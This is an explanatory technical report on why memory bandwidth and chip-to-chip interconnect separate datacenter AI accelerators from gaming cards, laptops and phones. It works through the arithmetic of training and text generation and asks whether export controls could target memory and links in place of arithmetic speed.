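# Memory bandwidth and interconnect as barriers between datacenter and consumer AI hardware

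## The parts of an AI computer and the question about them

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its own memory each second. Interconnect is whatever carries data between chips, from the very fast links inside a server or rack to the slower network between servers. Both distinguish the machines that train the largest AI models from consumer gaming cards, laptops and phones. These consumer devices now have a good deal of arithmetic power for AI, which their makers advertise in trillions of operations per second, but datacenter memory and links have not become common in them in the same way.

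The difference between datacenter and consumer hardware matters to governments that restrict who may buy AI chips. They mostly classify the chips by arithmetic speed. Whether memory and interconnect would be a better basis depends on what the hardware does when it trains or runs a model.

### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. Training adjusts the weights over many steps until the predictions are good.

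Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the chip runs a batch of text through the layers in order. Nearly all the work in a layer is matrix multiplication. The chip then compares the predictions with the tokens that came next and reduces the error to one number, the loss. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* (Jacob Austin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025), explains that every matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass. The step ends with the weight update, in which an algorithm called an optimiser shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

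This adds up to about six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. That works out to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). NVIDIA rates Rubin, its newest datacenter chip, at 4,000 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. One Rubin chip running nonstop at full speed would need about 50 years to do this training.

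Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of chips, which must then exchange data. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the weights and processes its own share of the batch. Each chip ends the backward pass with different gradients, so the chips must combine them before the update to keep the copies identical. Memory is a second reason for using many chips. With Adam, a common optimiser, the weights and the optimiser's running averages take up 10 bytes per weight in the textbook's example. At that rate, a 70-billion-weight model needs 700 GB before counting the intermediate results of the forward pass, while a Rubin chip holds 288 GB.

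### Generating one token of text

A trained model generates an answer in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once, much like a forward pass in training. Decode then produces the answer one token at a time. The chip cannot compute these tokens in parallel because each one depends on the previous one.

For every token of the answer, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and uses each one for one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB. A Rubin chip has a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, so it needs at least 7.3 milliseconds to read all the weights, while the arithmetic would take 0.035 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be busy about 0.5% of the time. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) gives a figure of about two operations per byte of weights, which matches one multiplication and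 one addition per weight if each weight takes up one byte.

Besides the weights, the chip has to reread the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate a cache of 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens of context and 42.9 GB at about 128,000. Operators can serve many users together so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each user, but they can't share a reading of the cache this way because each conversation has its own.

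Memory bandwidth is usually said to set the speed of generation, but rated bandwidth is only an upper limit, and small models on fast chips can fall far short of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements on four NVIDIA chips generating text for a single user with models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The L4, a modest datacenter card with 300 GB/s, reached roughly 81% of its rated bandwidth. The H100, NVIDIA's flagship of 2022, has 3,350 GB/s and reached only 27%. It has about eleven times the L4's rated bandwidth but generated text less than four times as fast.

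### Four places where the machine can be slow

Both kinds of work use the same four parts: the arithmetic units, the chip's own memory, the links to neighbouring chips, and the network among servers. Arithmetic time is the number of operations divided by the chip's operations per second. Transfer time is the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth of the memory, link or network that carries them. Chips can usually compute and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two limits the speed. *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the longer of the two times as the lower bound for a step and their sum as the upper bound.

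Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations performed per byte moved, determines whether arithmetic or data movement is the limit. A chip's break-even value is its peak FLOP/s divided by its bandwidth. The arithmetic units run out of data below that value and are the limit above it. The figures below are calculated from NVIDIA's specifications for one Rubin chip, with 16-bit arithmetic. The 140 GB in the last column is the size of a 70-billion-weight model's weights, and also of one full set of its gradients.

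| Place | Rated speed | FLOP the chip could do while one byte moves | Time to move 140 GB once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | 4,000 trillion FLOP/s | – | – |
| Own memory | 19.2 TB/s | about 210 | 7 milliseconds |
| Chip-to-chip links (NVLink) | 3 TB/s | about 1,300 | 47 milliseconds |
| Cluster network | 0.45 TB/s | about 8,900 | 311 milliseconds |

A one-way transfer takes about twice as long if the maker's figure counts both directions together, as NVIDIA's network figure does. Real systems also divide and overlap these transfers, so these times show how the transfers compare, not how long an actual step takes. A home internet connection of one gigabit per second would take almost 19 minutes to transfer the same 140 GB.

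Training and generation run into different limits. When a chip multiplies a batch of tokens by a matrix of 16-bit weights, every token uses the same weights, so the chip does roughly one operation per byte for each token in the batch. An H100 needs about 300 tokens before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit. Training batches run to millions of tokens, so each chip usually has enough that reading its own memory doesn't slow it down. Data transfer between chips is more likely to slow training. On Google's TPU v5p chip, pooling gradients in the simplest way requires at least 2,550 tokens per chip before arithmetic becomes the limit, or 850 if the chip uses its links in all three directions at once. Developers cannot freely raise the batch size to meet that number. *How to Scale Your Model* notes that very large batches bring diminishing returns and sometimes make training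 unstable.

To a first approximation, a chip's memory bandwidth limits how fast it generates text, and the links between chips limit how many can usefully train together. Memory capacity matters for both generation and training. Generation on several chips also depends on links, but the messages are small and frequent. Ma and Patterson (2026) argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the delay of each message then matters more than how much data a link can carry.

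Arithmetic speed has long grown faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, report that the 64-bit FLOP/s of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. Energy is part of the reason. Patel and Singh cite estimates that, in an older generation of chips, fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an operation on the chip took only a few.

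### Four classes of hardware

A datacenter accelerator, such as the H100 or Rubin, is an AI processor that sits in a server. It has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package and fast links to neighbouring accelerators. A gaming card is a graphics processor for a desktop computer. The current top model has 32 GB of unstacked memory and no NVLink, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page. Some laptops have a neural processing unit (NPU), which handles AI arithmetic, beside the ordinary processor. Microsoft's *NPU paves the way toward a more intelligent Windows* (2025) gives 40 trillion operations per second as the minimum for its Copilot+ line, and Qualcomm's *Snapdragon X2 Elite* page lists up to 85 trillion. A phone has a smaller version of this arrangement. The NPU in Qualcomm's newest flagship phone chips supports a model with 30 billion weights that uses about 3 billion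 of them at a time, tbreak reports.

Advertised arithmetic speeds are a poor way to compare these classes of hardware because they can refer to operations on numbers of different sizes. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090, a gaming card, at 3,352 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and Rubin at 4,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers. On 4-bit numbers, it rates Rubin at up to 50,000 trillion.

### Distributed and decentralised training

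*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two often-confused ways of training a large model across more than one building. Distributed training uses several distant sites under one operator, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Operators do this mainly to get enough electricity. The largest runs in 2025 already drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and few places can supply much more than that to a single site. Decentralised training pools hardware from many owners over the internet, as the start-up Prime Intellect did for its model INTELLECT-1. In the strict sense, it also has no central coordinator, and Kryś and colleagues found no project that met this definition by mid-2025.

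The two arrangements use much the same methods but pose different problems for a government. A company with three datacenters is one company with a known address, so a government can inspect it, license it or order it to stop, but with a pool of volunteers there may be nobody to regulate.

### What regulators count, and what they might count instead

Large training runs have been fairly easy to see and control because they needed rare machines that a few firms owned and kept in a few places. Researchers in AI governance have therefore argued that a state that can locate the machines can restrict their sale, ask their owners what they are training and, in an emergency, have them switched off.

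Rules that identify AI chips and training runs mostly count arithmetic. US export controls score a chip by its total processing performance, which multiplies its operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold on the total FLOP used to train a model. Neither measure accounts for how fast data reaches the arithmetic units. A gaming card can do a lot of arithmetic but have no fast links to other chips, which makes it far less useful in a large cluster than its score suggests. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* proposes a text-generation chip with less arithmetic capacity and lower bandwidth than today's accelerators, but more memory. An arithmetic score would rank such a chip low even if it could hold and run a larger model.

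Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could target the use of chips for training at scale more precisely by also including criteria for the networking equipment inside servers and for the bandwidth and delay of chip memory. Based on the arithmetic above, the case for including links is stronger for training, while memory bandwidth has more to do with running models.

The first question is whether large-scale training will continue to depend on fast memory and fast links. If so, even in part, the second is whether rules aimed at those parts would stay meaningful for longer than rules based on counting arithmetic operations. They might not, because a part can be essential to training and still be a bad thing to regulate, for instance if a rival country learns to make it.

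"Durable" needs a precise definition for the same reason. A barrier may withstand product trends, software or substitute suppliers without withstanding all three. For example, a new memory factory in China would weaken an export control without changing what a phone can do.

Durability against product trends means that ordinary devices do not come to include the part through normal product development. Ma and Patterson regard HBM as infeasible in mobile devices, and its rising cost makes it less suited to mass products. They find that the cost of a gigabyte of HBM rose to 1.35 times its 2023 level by 2025, while the cost of a gigabyte of standard DDR4 memory fell to 0.54 times its 2022 level by 2025. Prices of all memory then jumped in 2026, but they expect the costs of HBM and DDR4 to keep diverging.

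A part is durable against software if no new method removes the need for it. The links look less durable than the memory. Kryś and colleagues report methods that cut the exchanges among copies of a model by up to a factor of 500, and in the INTELLECT-1 run the participants synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These methods reduce traffic between copies, but each copy's weights, gradients and optimiser data still need memory. Software can also shrink the weights by storing them in fewer bits, which helps most with running a finished model. At 4 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes 35 GB instead of 140 GB.

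Durability against substitute suppliers means that a buyer cut off by one government cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), 97% of the world's HBM wafers come from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, and one American company, Micron. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT was then producing HBM comparable to what South Korean firms first made in 2016, and was developing a newer generation that would put it three to four years behind them.

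## Memory bandwidth in datacenter chips, gaming cards and laptops

HBM, GDDR and LPDDR are all forms of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge. They differ mainly in how they connect to the processor. Bandwidth is the number of data wires multiplied by the bits each wire carries per second. HBM uses a very large number of fairly slow wires. GDDR, the memory in gaming cards, has far fewer wires but runs each one much faster. LPDDR, the memory in laptops and phones, gives up bandwidth to save power.

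### How the three kinds of memory work

An HBM stack contains up to 16 DRAM dies, thin pieces of silicon circuitry joined by vertical connections called through-silicon vias. A logic die at the bottom handles traffic to and from the processor. According to AI Frontiers, the stack and the processor sit side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon that carries the wires between them. These wires are much finer than those on a circuit board, so thousands fit, and they are short, so carrying each bit takes little energy.

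A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data pins. Ma and Patterson list a speed of 8 gigabits per second per pin, or 2,048 GB/s per stack. The previous generation, HBM3E, had faster pins, at up to 9.8 gigabits per second, but only 1,024 of them, so a stack reached 1,254 GB/s. NVIDIA's Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks, with 16,384 data pins in total. Its bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s works out to about 9.4 gigabits per second per pin, somewhat above Ma and Patterson's figure.

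HBM delivers more data at once than other memory, but it does not respond to a request any sooner. Ma and Patterson put the delay of a read at 10 to 100 nanoseconds for HBM4, LPDDR5 and the DDR5 in ordinary servers.

On a gaming card, the memory chips sit on the circuit board around the processor, which leaves much less room for wires. The RTX 5090 has 512 data wires, each carrying 28 gigabits per second, for a total of 1,792 GB/s. A single HBM4 stack has four times as many wires and slightly more bandwidth, although each wire runs at less than a third of the speed.

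Sending data that fast across a circuit board is difficult because the signals pick up noise. According to NVIDIA, the GDDR7 memory in this card uses three voltage levels, which carry 1.5 bits per cycle. (Two three-level signals have nine combinations, enough for three bits.) The older GDDR6X used four levels and carried 2 bits per cycle. Three levels can be spaced further apart than four, so the receiver can distinguish them more reliably, and NVIDIA could raise the speed of each wire from 21 to 28 gigabits per second.

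GDDR is much cheaper to build with than HBM because it needs no interposer or stacking. AI Frontiers reports that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. But GDDR provides less capacity as well as less bandwidth. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, less than the 36 GB in one of Rubin's eight HBM stacks.

In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, a 16 GB module of LPDDR5 supplies 51 GB/s and uses 3 watts, while a 48 GB stack of a slower grade of HBM4 supplies 1,638 GB/s and uses 40 watts. HBM therefore moves more than twice as much data per watt. Matching the stack's bandwidth would take 32 LPDDR5 modules, which would use 96 watts but hold 512 GB, more than ten times as much as the stack. HBM is the most efficient of these memories when it is busy, but one stack at full speed uses far more power than a phone can get rid of as heat.

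A computer maker can also build a wide connection to LPDDR. Apple does this in its desktop computers, where the ordinary processor and the graphics processor share one pool of "unified" memory. Apple's *Mac Studio* page lists 614 GB/s for the M5 Max chip and 1.2 TB/s for the M5 Ultra, which Apple (2026) introduced in August. A connection with 512 data wires, each carrying 9.6 gigabits per second, would deliver the M5 Max's bandwidth. The M5 Ultra supports up to 512 GB of memory, far more than any single NVIDIA chip holds, and has about two-thirds of the RTX 5090's bandwidth.

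### The roofline model

Whether a chip needs all this bandwidth depends on the work it does. The roofline model puts the earlier comparison of arithmetic time and transfer time into one formula:

time = max(operations ÷ peak FLOP/s, bytes moved ÷ bandwidth)

At the break-even point the two times are equal, so

operations ÷ peak FLOP/s = bytes moved ÷ bandwidth

and, after rearranging,

operations ÷ bytes moved = peak FLOP/s ÷ bandwidth

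The left side is the arithmetic intensity of the work. The right side depends only on the chip, and the teaching slides of ATPESC (2026), a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, call it the "machine balance". The chip's speed is the intensity multiplied by the bandwidth until the intensity reaches the machine balance, and above that the chip runs at its peak speed. A graph of speed against intensity therefore slopes up and then goes flat, which gives the model its name.

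An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and has 3.35 TB/s of bandwidth, so its break-even point is 295 operations per byte. An RTX 5090 can do 209.5 trillion and has 1.792 TB/s, so it breaks even at 117. *How to Scale Your Model* notes that H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their claimed peak, which would lower their break-even point to about 240 or 250.

### Bandwidth and arithmetic compared

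The arithmetic figures in the table are "dense" rates, which assume the chip skips no operations. The H100's dense rate is half the 1,979 trillion operations per second that NVIDIA advertises, because the chip reaches the advertised rate only if half the numbers in one matrix are zeros in a regular pattern that lets it skip them.

| Device | 16-bit dense arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Break-even intensity (FLOP per byte) | Bandwidth per 1,000 FLOP (bytes) |
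|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | 4,000 | 19,200 | 288 | 208 | 4.8 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 80 | 295 | 3.4 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 209.5 | 1,792 | 32 | 117 | 8.6 |
| Apple M5 Ultra | – | 1,200 | up to 512 | – | – |
| Laptop NPU (example) | about 20 | 102 | 32 | about 195 | 5.1 |
| Phone (example) | – | 51 | 16 | – | – |

The Rubin row uses NVIDIA's current figure of 19.2 TB/s. Earlier coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*, gave 22 TB/s. At that bandwidth, the break-even point would fall to about 182.

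The laptop and phone rows are illustrations. The laptop has two of the LPDDR5 modules described above, and the phone has one. The laptop's NPU just meets Microsoft's minimum of 40 trillion operations per second for a Copilot+ computer. NPU ratings normally refer to 8-bit numbers, so the table uses half that speed as an estimate for 16-bit numbers. Many recent laptops and phones use the faster LPDDR5X and have more bandwidth than these examples.

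Apple advertises the M5 Ultra by its core counts and memory bandwidth, and phone makers rarely publish a 16-bit compute rate. The M5 Ultra has 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth, so it would need about 140 trillion FLOP/s to match the RTX 5090's ratio of compute to bandwidth, and about 354 trillion to match the H100's.

For each operation it can do, the RTX 5090 has 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth as the H100 and 1.8 times as much as Rubin. The H100 has nearly twice the gaming card's bandwidth, but it can do 4.7 times as many operations per second. The table therefore contradicts the assumption, which people often make, that gaming cards are unsuited to training because their memory cannot keep up with their arithmetic. Cheaper cards in the same family are similar, with break-even points of about 117 for the RTX 5080 and 92 for the RTX 5070.

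The RTX 5090's arithmetic figure is arguably too low. A matrix multiplication adds up many products, and the 209.5 trillion rate applies when the card keeps the running totals in 32 bits, as developers normally do in training to avoid rounding errors. With 16-bit totals, the card runs twice as fast and its break-even point rises to 234, which is above Rubin's but still below the H100's.

The result also depends on how many bits each number uses. With 8-bit numbers, the break-even points are about 911 for Rubin, 591 for the H100 and 234 for the RTX 5090, so the gaming card's relative advantage over Rubin grows. NVIDIA has put much of Rubin's extra arithmetic capacity into these smaller formats.

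Although the gaming card has more bandwidth per operation, the H100 is faster at every intensity in the roofline model. It is 1.9 times as fast on very low-intensity work, where bandwidth limits speed. Its lead widens above an intensity of 117, where the gaming card is already at its peak, and at 295 the H100 is 4.7 times as fast.

### Why large matrix multiplications keep the chip busy

The large matrix multiplications that make up most of training reuse their data many times. Suppose a chip multiplies two square matrices with n rows and n columns. The result has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the work comes to about 2n³ operations. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, each matrix takes up 2n² bytes. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, moving 6n² bytes in all. The intensity is therefore

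2n³ ÷ 6n² = n ÷ 3

An H100 reaches its break-even point when n is about 885, and an RTX 5090 when n is about 350. The matrices in large language models are much bigger. With n at 8,192, the intensity is about 2,730. The H100 needs 1.1 milliseconds for the arithmetic and 0.12 for the memory traffic, while the RTX 5090 needs 5.2 and 0.22 milliseconds, respectively. Both chips spend far longer on the arithmetic, so doubling their memory bandwidth would hardly change the time.

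This calculation assumes that each number travels between memory and chip only once. A large matrix does not fit in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, so the software cuts it into tiles and loads some numbers repeatedly. *How to Scale Your Model* derives the resulting intensity, which for square tiles is about half the length of a tile's side. The H100 would therefore need tiles about 590 numbers wide, and the RTX 5090 about 234. A larger shared cache on the chip makes this easier because it can supply many of the repeated loads in place of main memory. The RTX 5090 has 96 MB of such cache.

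Real training matrices are rarely square. One matrix holds the batch, with a row for each of B tokens and D numbers in each row. The other holds the weights and has D rows and F columns. The textbook gives the intensity as BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF), which is the same as

1 ÷ (1/B + 1/D + 1/F)

The smallest of the three numbers affects the result most. In one of the textbook's examples, a batch of two million tokens spread over 128 chips leaves each chip with about 16,000 tokens. If D and F are both 8,192, the intensity is almost 3,300, well above the break-even point of every chip in the table.

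### Why generating text is different

When a model writes an answer for one user, B is 1, and the formula gives an intensity of almost exactly 1, however large the weight matrices are. At that intensity, an H100 can use at most 0.34% of its arithmetic capacity, and an RTX 5090 about 0.85%.

Bandwidth therefore sets an upper limit on the speed of text generation. A model with 8 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 GB. Dividing bandwidth by that size gives a maximum of about 840 tokens per second on an H100, 450 on an RTX 5090, 300 on an M5 Ultra, 26 on the example laptop and 13 on the example phone. Real speeds can be well below these limits, as in the H100 measurements described earlier. Arithmetic speed has almost no effect on the limits, so a laptop with an NPU twice as fast but the same memory would generate text no faster.

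Prefill, the phase in which the chip reads the prompt, has a much higher intensity, so faster arithmetic does help the user here. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for AI systems, finds that one model, Qwen3, needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation when generating text as when reading the prompt. For a 10,000-token prompt, the 8-billion-weight model needs about 160 trillion operations for its weights alone. At peak speed, this takes 0.16 seconds on an H100, 0.76 seconds on an RTX 5090 and 8 seconds on the example laptop.

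Serving many users at once raises the intensity of generation, meaning the number of operations per byte read from memory. With 16-bit weights, the intensity roughly equals the number of users, so an H100 would need about 295 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy and an RTX 5090 about 117. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic, the chip does four operations per byte for each user, so these numbers fall to about 74 and 29.

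The key-value cache limits the gain from adding users. Each user adds a separate matrix to the formula, so the bytes increase as fast as the operations. A worked problem in *How to Scale Your Model* shows that multiplying each item in a batch by its own matrix of 8-bit numbers has an intensity of about 2, whatever the batch size. The caches also take up memory, so a gaming card may run out of room for conversations before it has enough of them to use all its arithmetic capacity.

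*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes separate versions of Google's newest chip for the two kinds of work, the TPU 8t for large-scale training and the TPU 8i for generating text. The training chip can do more arithmetic, at 12,600 trillion 4-bit operations per second versus 10,100 trillion, but has less memory bandwidth, at 6.5 TB/s versus 8.6 TB/s. It can do about 1,930 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with about 1,170 for the TPU 8i. The training chip is also smaller and has six stacks of HBM instead of eight, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*.

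The training chip also has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than Google's previous chip. Tom's Hardware cites an analysis suggesting that Google chose slower memory to get more usable chips from production and lower the cost of each. Google still reports up to 2.7 times the previous chip's training performance per dollar. Many things changed between the two generations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory, but slower memory would be a strange choice if bandwidth were the main limit on training.

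### The parts of training that bandwidth still limits

Some steps in training do very little arithmetic on each number. After a matrix multiplication, the chip may add two sets of results, apply a simple function to each number, or rescale the numbers to keep them in a useful range (normalisation). Adding two 16-bit numbers takes one operation, but the chip reads four bytes and writes two, so the intensity is one-sixth of an operation per byte. University of Washington course notes make the same point about the sigmoid, a function that squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1.

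These steps run on the chip's standard cores, which are much slower than the matrix units that produce the headline arithmetic figures, according to the lecture slides *Scaling on GPUs*. For 32-bit arithmetic, that lowers the break-even point to about 20 operations per byte on the H100 and 58 on the RTX 5090, but the simple steps are still far below it.

After a chip multiplies a batch by a weight matrix, it may read and write every result once to apply a simple function. For a matrix with 8,192 numbers on each side, this extra pass takes an estimated 7% as long as the multiplication on an H100. On an RTX 5090 it takes about 3%, because the gaming card has more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. These percentages don't depend on the number of tokens. A layer has several steps like this, so the time can add up. Programmers reduce it by "fusing" steps, which means doing several of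 them while the numbers are still on the chip.

Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, includes a step called softmax that turns scores into proportions. A simple program writes the whole table of scores to memory and reads it back, which is slow for long texts. Modern software processes the table in small blocks and never stores all of it. Google designed the TPU 8t to run softmax and normalisation while it multiplies matrices. The chip also has a separate unit for embedding lookups, which fetch a list of numbers for each token and involve almost no arithmetic.

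The weight update at the end of each step is also limited by bandwidth. With the Adam optimiser, the chip reads the 10 bytes per weight from the earlier example and a 2-byte gradient, does about a dozen operations, and writes 10 bytes back. For a model with one billion weights, that is 22 GB of traffic, which takes 6.6 milliseconds on an H100 and 12 milliseconds on an RTX 5090. The forward and backward passes for 16,384 tokens would take at least 99 milliseconds on the H100 and 469 on the RTX 5090, so the update is a small part of the step on both chips, especially the RTX 5090. Its share grows when each chip processes fewer tokens.

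In mixture-of-experts models, memory bandwidth can again limit the matrix multiplications. These models contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, the average expert receives 1/32 of the batch. An H100 would then need a batch of about 9,400 tokens, instead of 295, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Large training runs can reach this by gathering tokens for the same expert from many chips, but that adds traffic on the links between chips. *FengHuang* reports that this growing sparsity has been pushing even prompt reading towards the memory limit.

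The largest exception is a stage of training that consists partly of generating text. After a model has learned to predict text, developers commonly have it write many answers to problems and then train it on the ones that score well. Writing the answers has the same low intensity as ordinary generation, although developers can produce many at once. Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google designed the TPU 8i, the chip with more bandwidth, for this stage as well as for serving users. As developers use more of their computing power for this stage, memory bandwidth becomes more important to training as a whole.

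### Five gaming cards and one H100

The RTX 5090 has more memory bandwidth per operation than the H100. According to the data sheets, five RTX 5090s together have slightly more 16-bit arithmetic throughput than one H100 (1,048 trillion FLOP/s), 2.7 times the memory bandwidth (9 TB/s) and twice the memory (160 GB). Their main disadvantage on the data sheets is power, since they use up to 2,875 watts and an H100 uses up to 700.

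Nineteen RTX 5090s come close to the 16-bit arithmetic rate of Rubin, the newest chip, and again have more memory bandwidth, with a combined 34 TB/s compared with Rubin's 19.2 TB/s. Rubin does far better at lower precision, so matching its 8-bit training rate would take about 42 of the gaming cards, which would have nearly four times its bandwidth.

NVIDIA's product range suggests that the memory gap is largely a design choice. A conference presentation by NVIDIA (2025) says that the RTX 5090's generation of gaming chips shares its architecture with the company's datacenter chips but is optimised for graphics. The datacenter version has eight stacks of HBM and up to 8 TB/s of bandwidth, about 4.5 times that of the gaming card, but it also has about nine times the arithmetic throughput at 4-bit precision.

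Memory bandwidth therefore explains much of the difference in how fast single devices generate text, including why a phone is so much slower than a gaming card and why an Apple desktop can come fairly close to one. It does not explain why developers avoid gaming cards for the largest training runs, since the main multiplications in training keep a gaming card's arithmetic units fully busy more easily than an H100's.

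The totals for five cards also assume that they can work as one machine. Each card can read only its own 32 GB at full speed, so a larger model has to be split across cards, which must then exchange results as they compute. An H100 has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth for this. The RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, so it has to use the computer's general-purpose PCI Express connection, which NVIDIA rates at 128 GB/s on the H100.

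## Why a large model needs many chips with fast links

Five RTX 5090s can replace an H100 only if they can share one model and exchange results quickly enough. Developers have to divide large models among chips because training takes several times as much memory as the finished model. How they divide a model determines how much data the chips must send each other.

### How much memory training takes

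Developers usually train in mixed precision, using 16-bit numbers for the matrix multiplications and 32-bit numbers for the weight update. One update is often too small to change a 16-bit weight, so the chip also keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts the memory that mixed-precision training takes with the Adam optimiser.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
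|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses this count. *How to Scale Your Model* counts 10 bytes per weight, which excludes the gradient and the 32-bit copy.

At 16 bytes each, 70 billion parameters take up 1.12 TB. That fills the memory of 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s, and nearly fills that of four Rubin chips. Three Apple M5 Ultra desktops with 512 GB each could also hold it, so memory capacity alone does not rule out consumer devices.

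Training runs need more memory than this because the chips must also store activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass reuses. In Rajbhandari and colleagues' example, GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, needs 24 GB by the 16-byte count and about 60 GB more for activations with a batch of 32 texts. Storing only some activations and recomputing the rest cuts the 60 GB to about 8 GB but adds 33% to the computation. Free memory can also break up into pieces too small to use, and in extreme cases the researchers saw training runs fail with over 30% of the memory still free.

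Memory sets the minimum number of chips, but finishing training on time usually requires far more. Fourteen H100s running at full speed would need about 14 years to perform the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Llama 3 70B. Finishing in 90 days at 40% utilisation (the share of peak arithmetic that goes into useful work) would require about 2,050 H100s or 9,700 RTX 5090s.

### Four ways to divide the work

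In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has its own copy of the model. Once per step, the copies combine their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, which adds them up and returns the total to every copy. In one common method, the chips form a ring. Each chip passes part of its gradients to the next, which adds its own and passes the sum on. After one trip around the ring, each chip has the complete total for one part, and a second trip distributes the totals. With N copies, each sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, or nearly twice their size when N is large. For 70 billion 16-bit gradients, each copy sends about 280 GB per step, however many tokens the step contains.

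Storing a full copy on every chip wastes memory, so Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed dividing the stored data among the chips. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters trained on 64 chips, each chip would normally hold 120 GB. Dividing the optimiser's data lowers that to 31 GB, dividing the gradients as well lowers it to 17 GB, and dividing the weights too lowers it to 1.9 GB. The first two divisions add no traffic, but the third adds 50% because each chip has to fetch every layer's weights from the others for the forward pass and again for the backward pass. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes the third division as inefficient on systems with slow links or with small batches. With all three, each chip training a 70-billion-parameter model would send about 420 GB per training step. That takes 8.4 seconds on an H100's 400-gigabit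 network connection and almost six minutes on a 10-gigabit Ethernet port.

Pipeline parallelism assigns successive groups of layers to different chips. In a model like Llama 3 70B, each token is a list of 8,192 numbers as it passes between layers, or 16 KB at 16 bits. A chip sends this list to the next chip in the forward pass and receives a gradient of the same size in the backward pass. The messages are small, but chips can sit idle while they wait for work to reach them. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the idle share for a simple schedule with S stages and m microbatches as

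(S − 1) ÷ (S − 1 + m)

In a pipeline with eight stages, each stage is idle 47% of the time with 8 microbatches and 18% with 32. Newer schedules can almost eliminate this idle time by postponing some of the backward pass to fill the gaps, but they use more memory.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer across chips. Every chip works on every token but computes only part of the result, so the chips must combine their partial results in an all-reduce before they can continue. Each layer usually needs four all-reduces, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, tensor parallelism requires the most frequent communication of the four methods, so developers use it only over fast links such as NVLink.

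Expert parallelism places different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a chip sends the numbers representing a token to the chips that hold the chosen experts, then collects the results. Sul, Lim and colleagues (2025) report in *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* that communication can take up nearly half the running time of these layers.

The first three rows below are for a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers. The expert row uses the sizes of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, and assumes that each chosen expert is on a different chip.

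| Form of parallelism | What the chips send | How often | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 280 GB per copy of the model |
| Pipeline | Token values and their gradients | At each boundary between stages | 33 KB per token per boundary |
| Tensor (8 chips) | Partial results | Four times per layer | 9 MB per token from each chip |
| Expert | Token values and the experts' results | Twice per layer in each pass | About 190 KB per token per layer in the forward pass |

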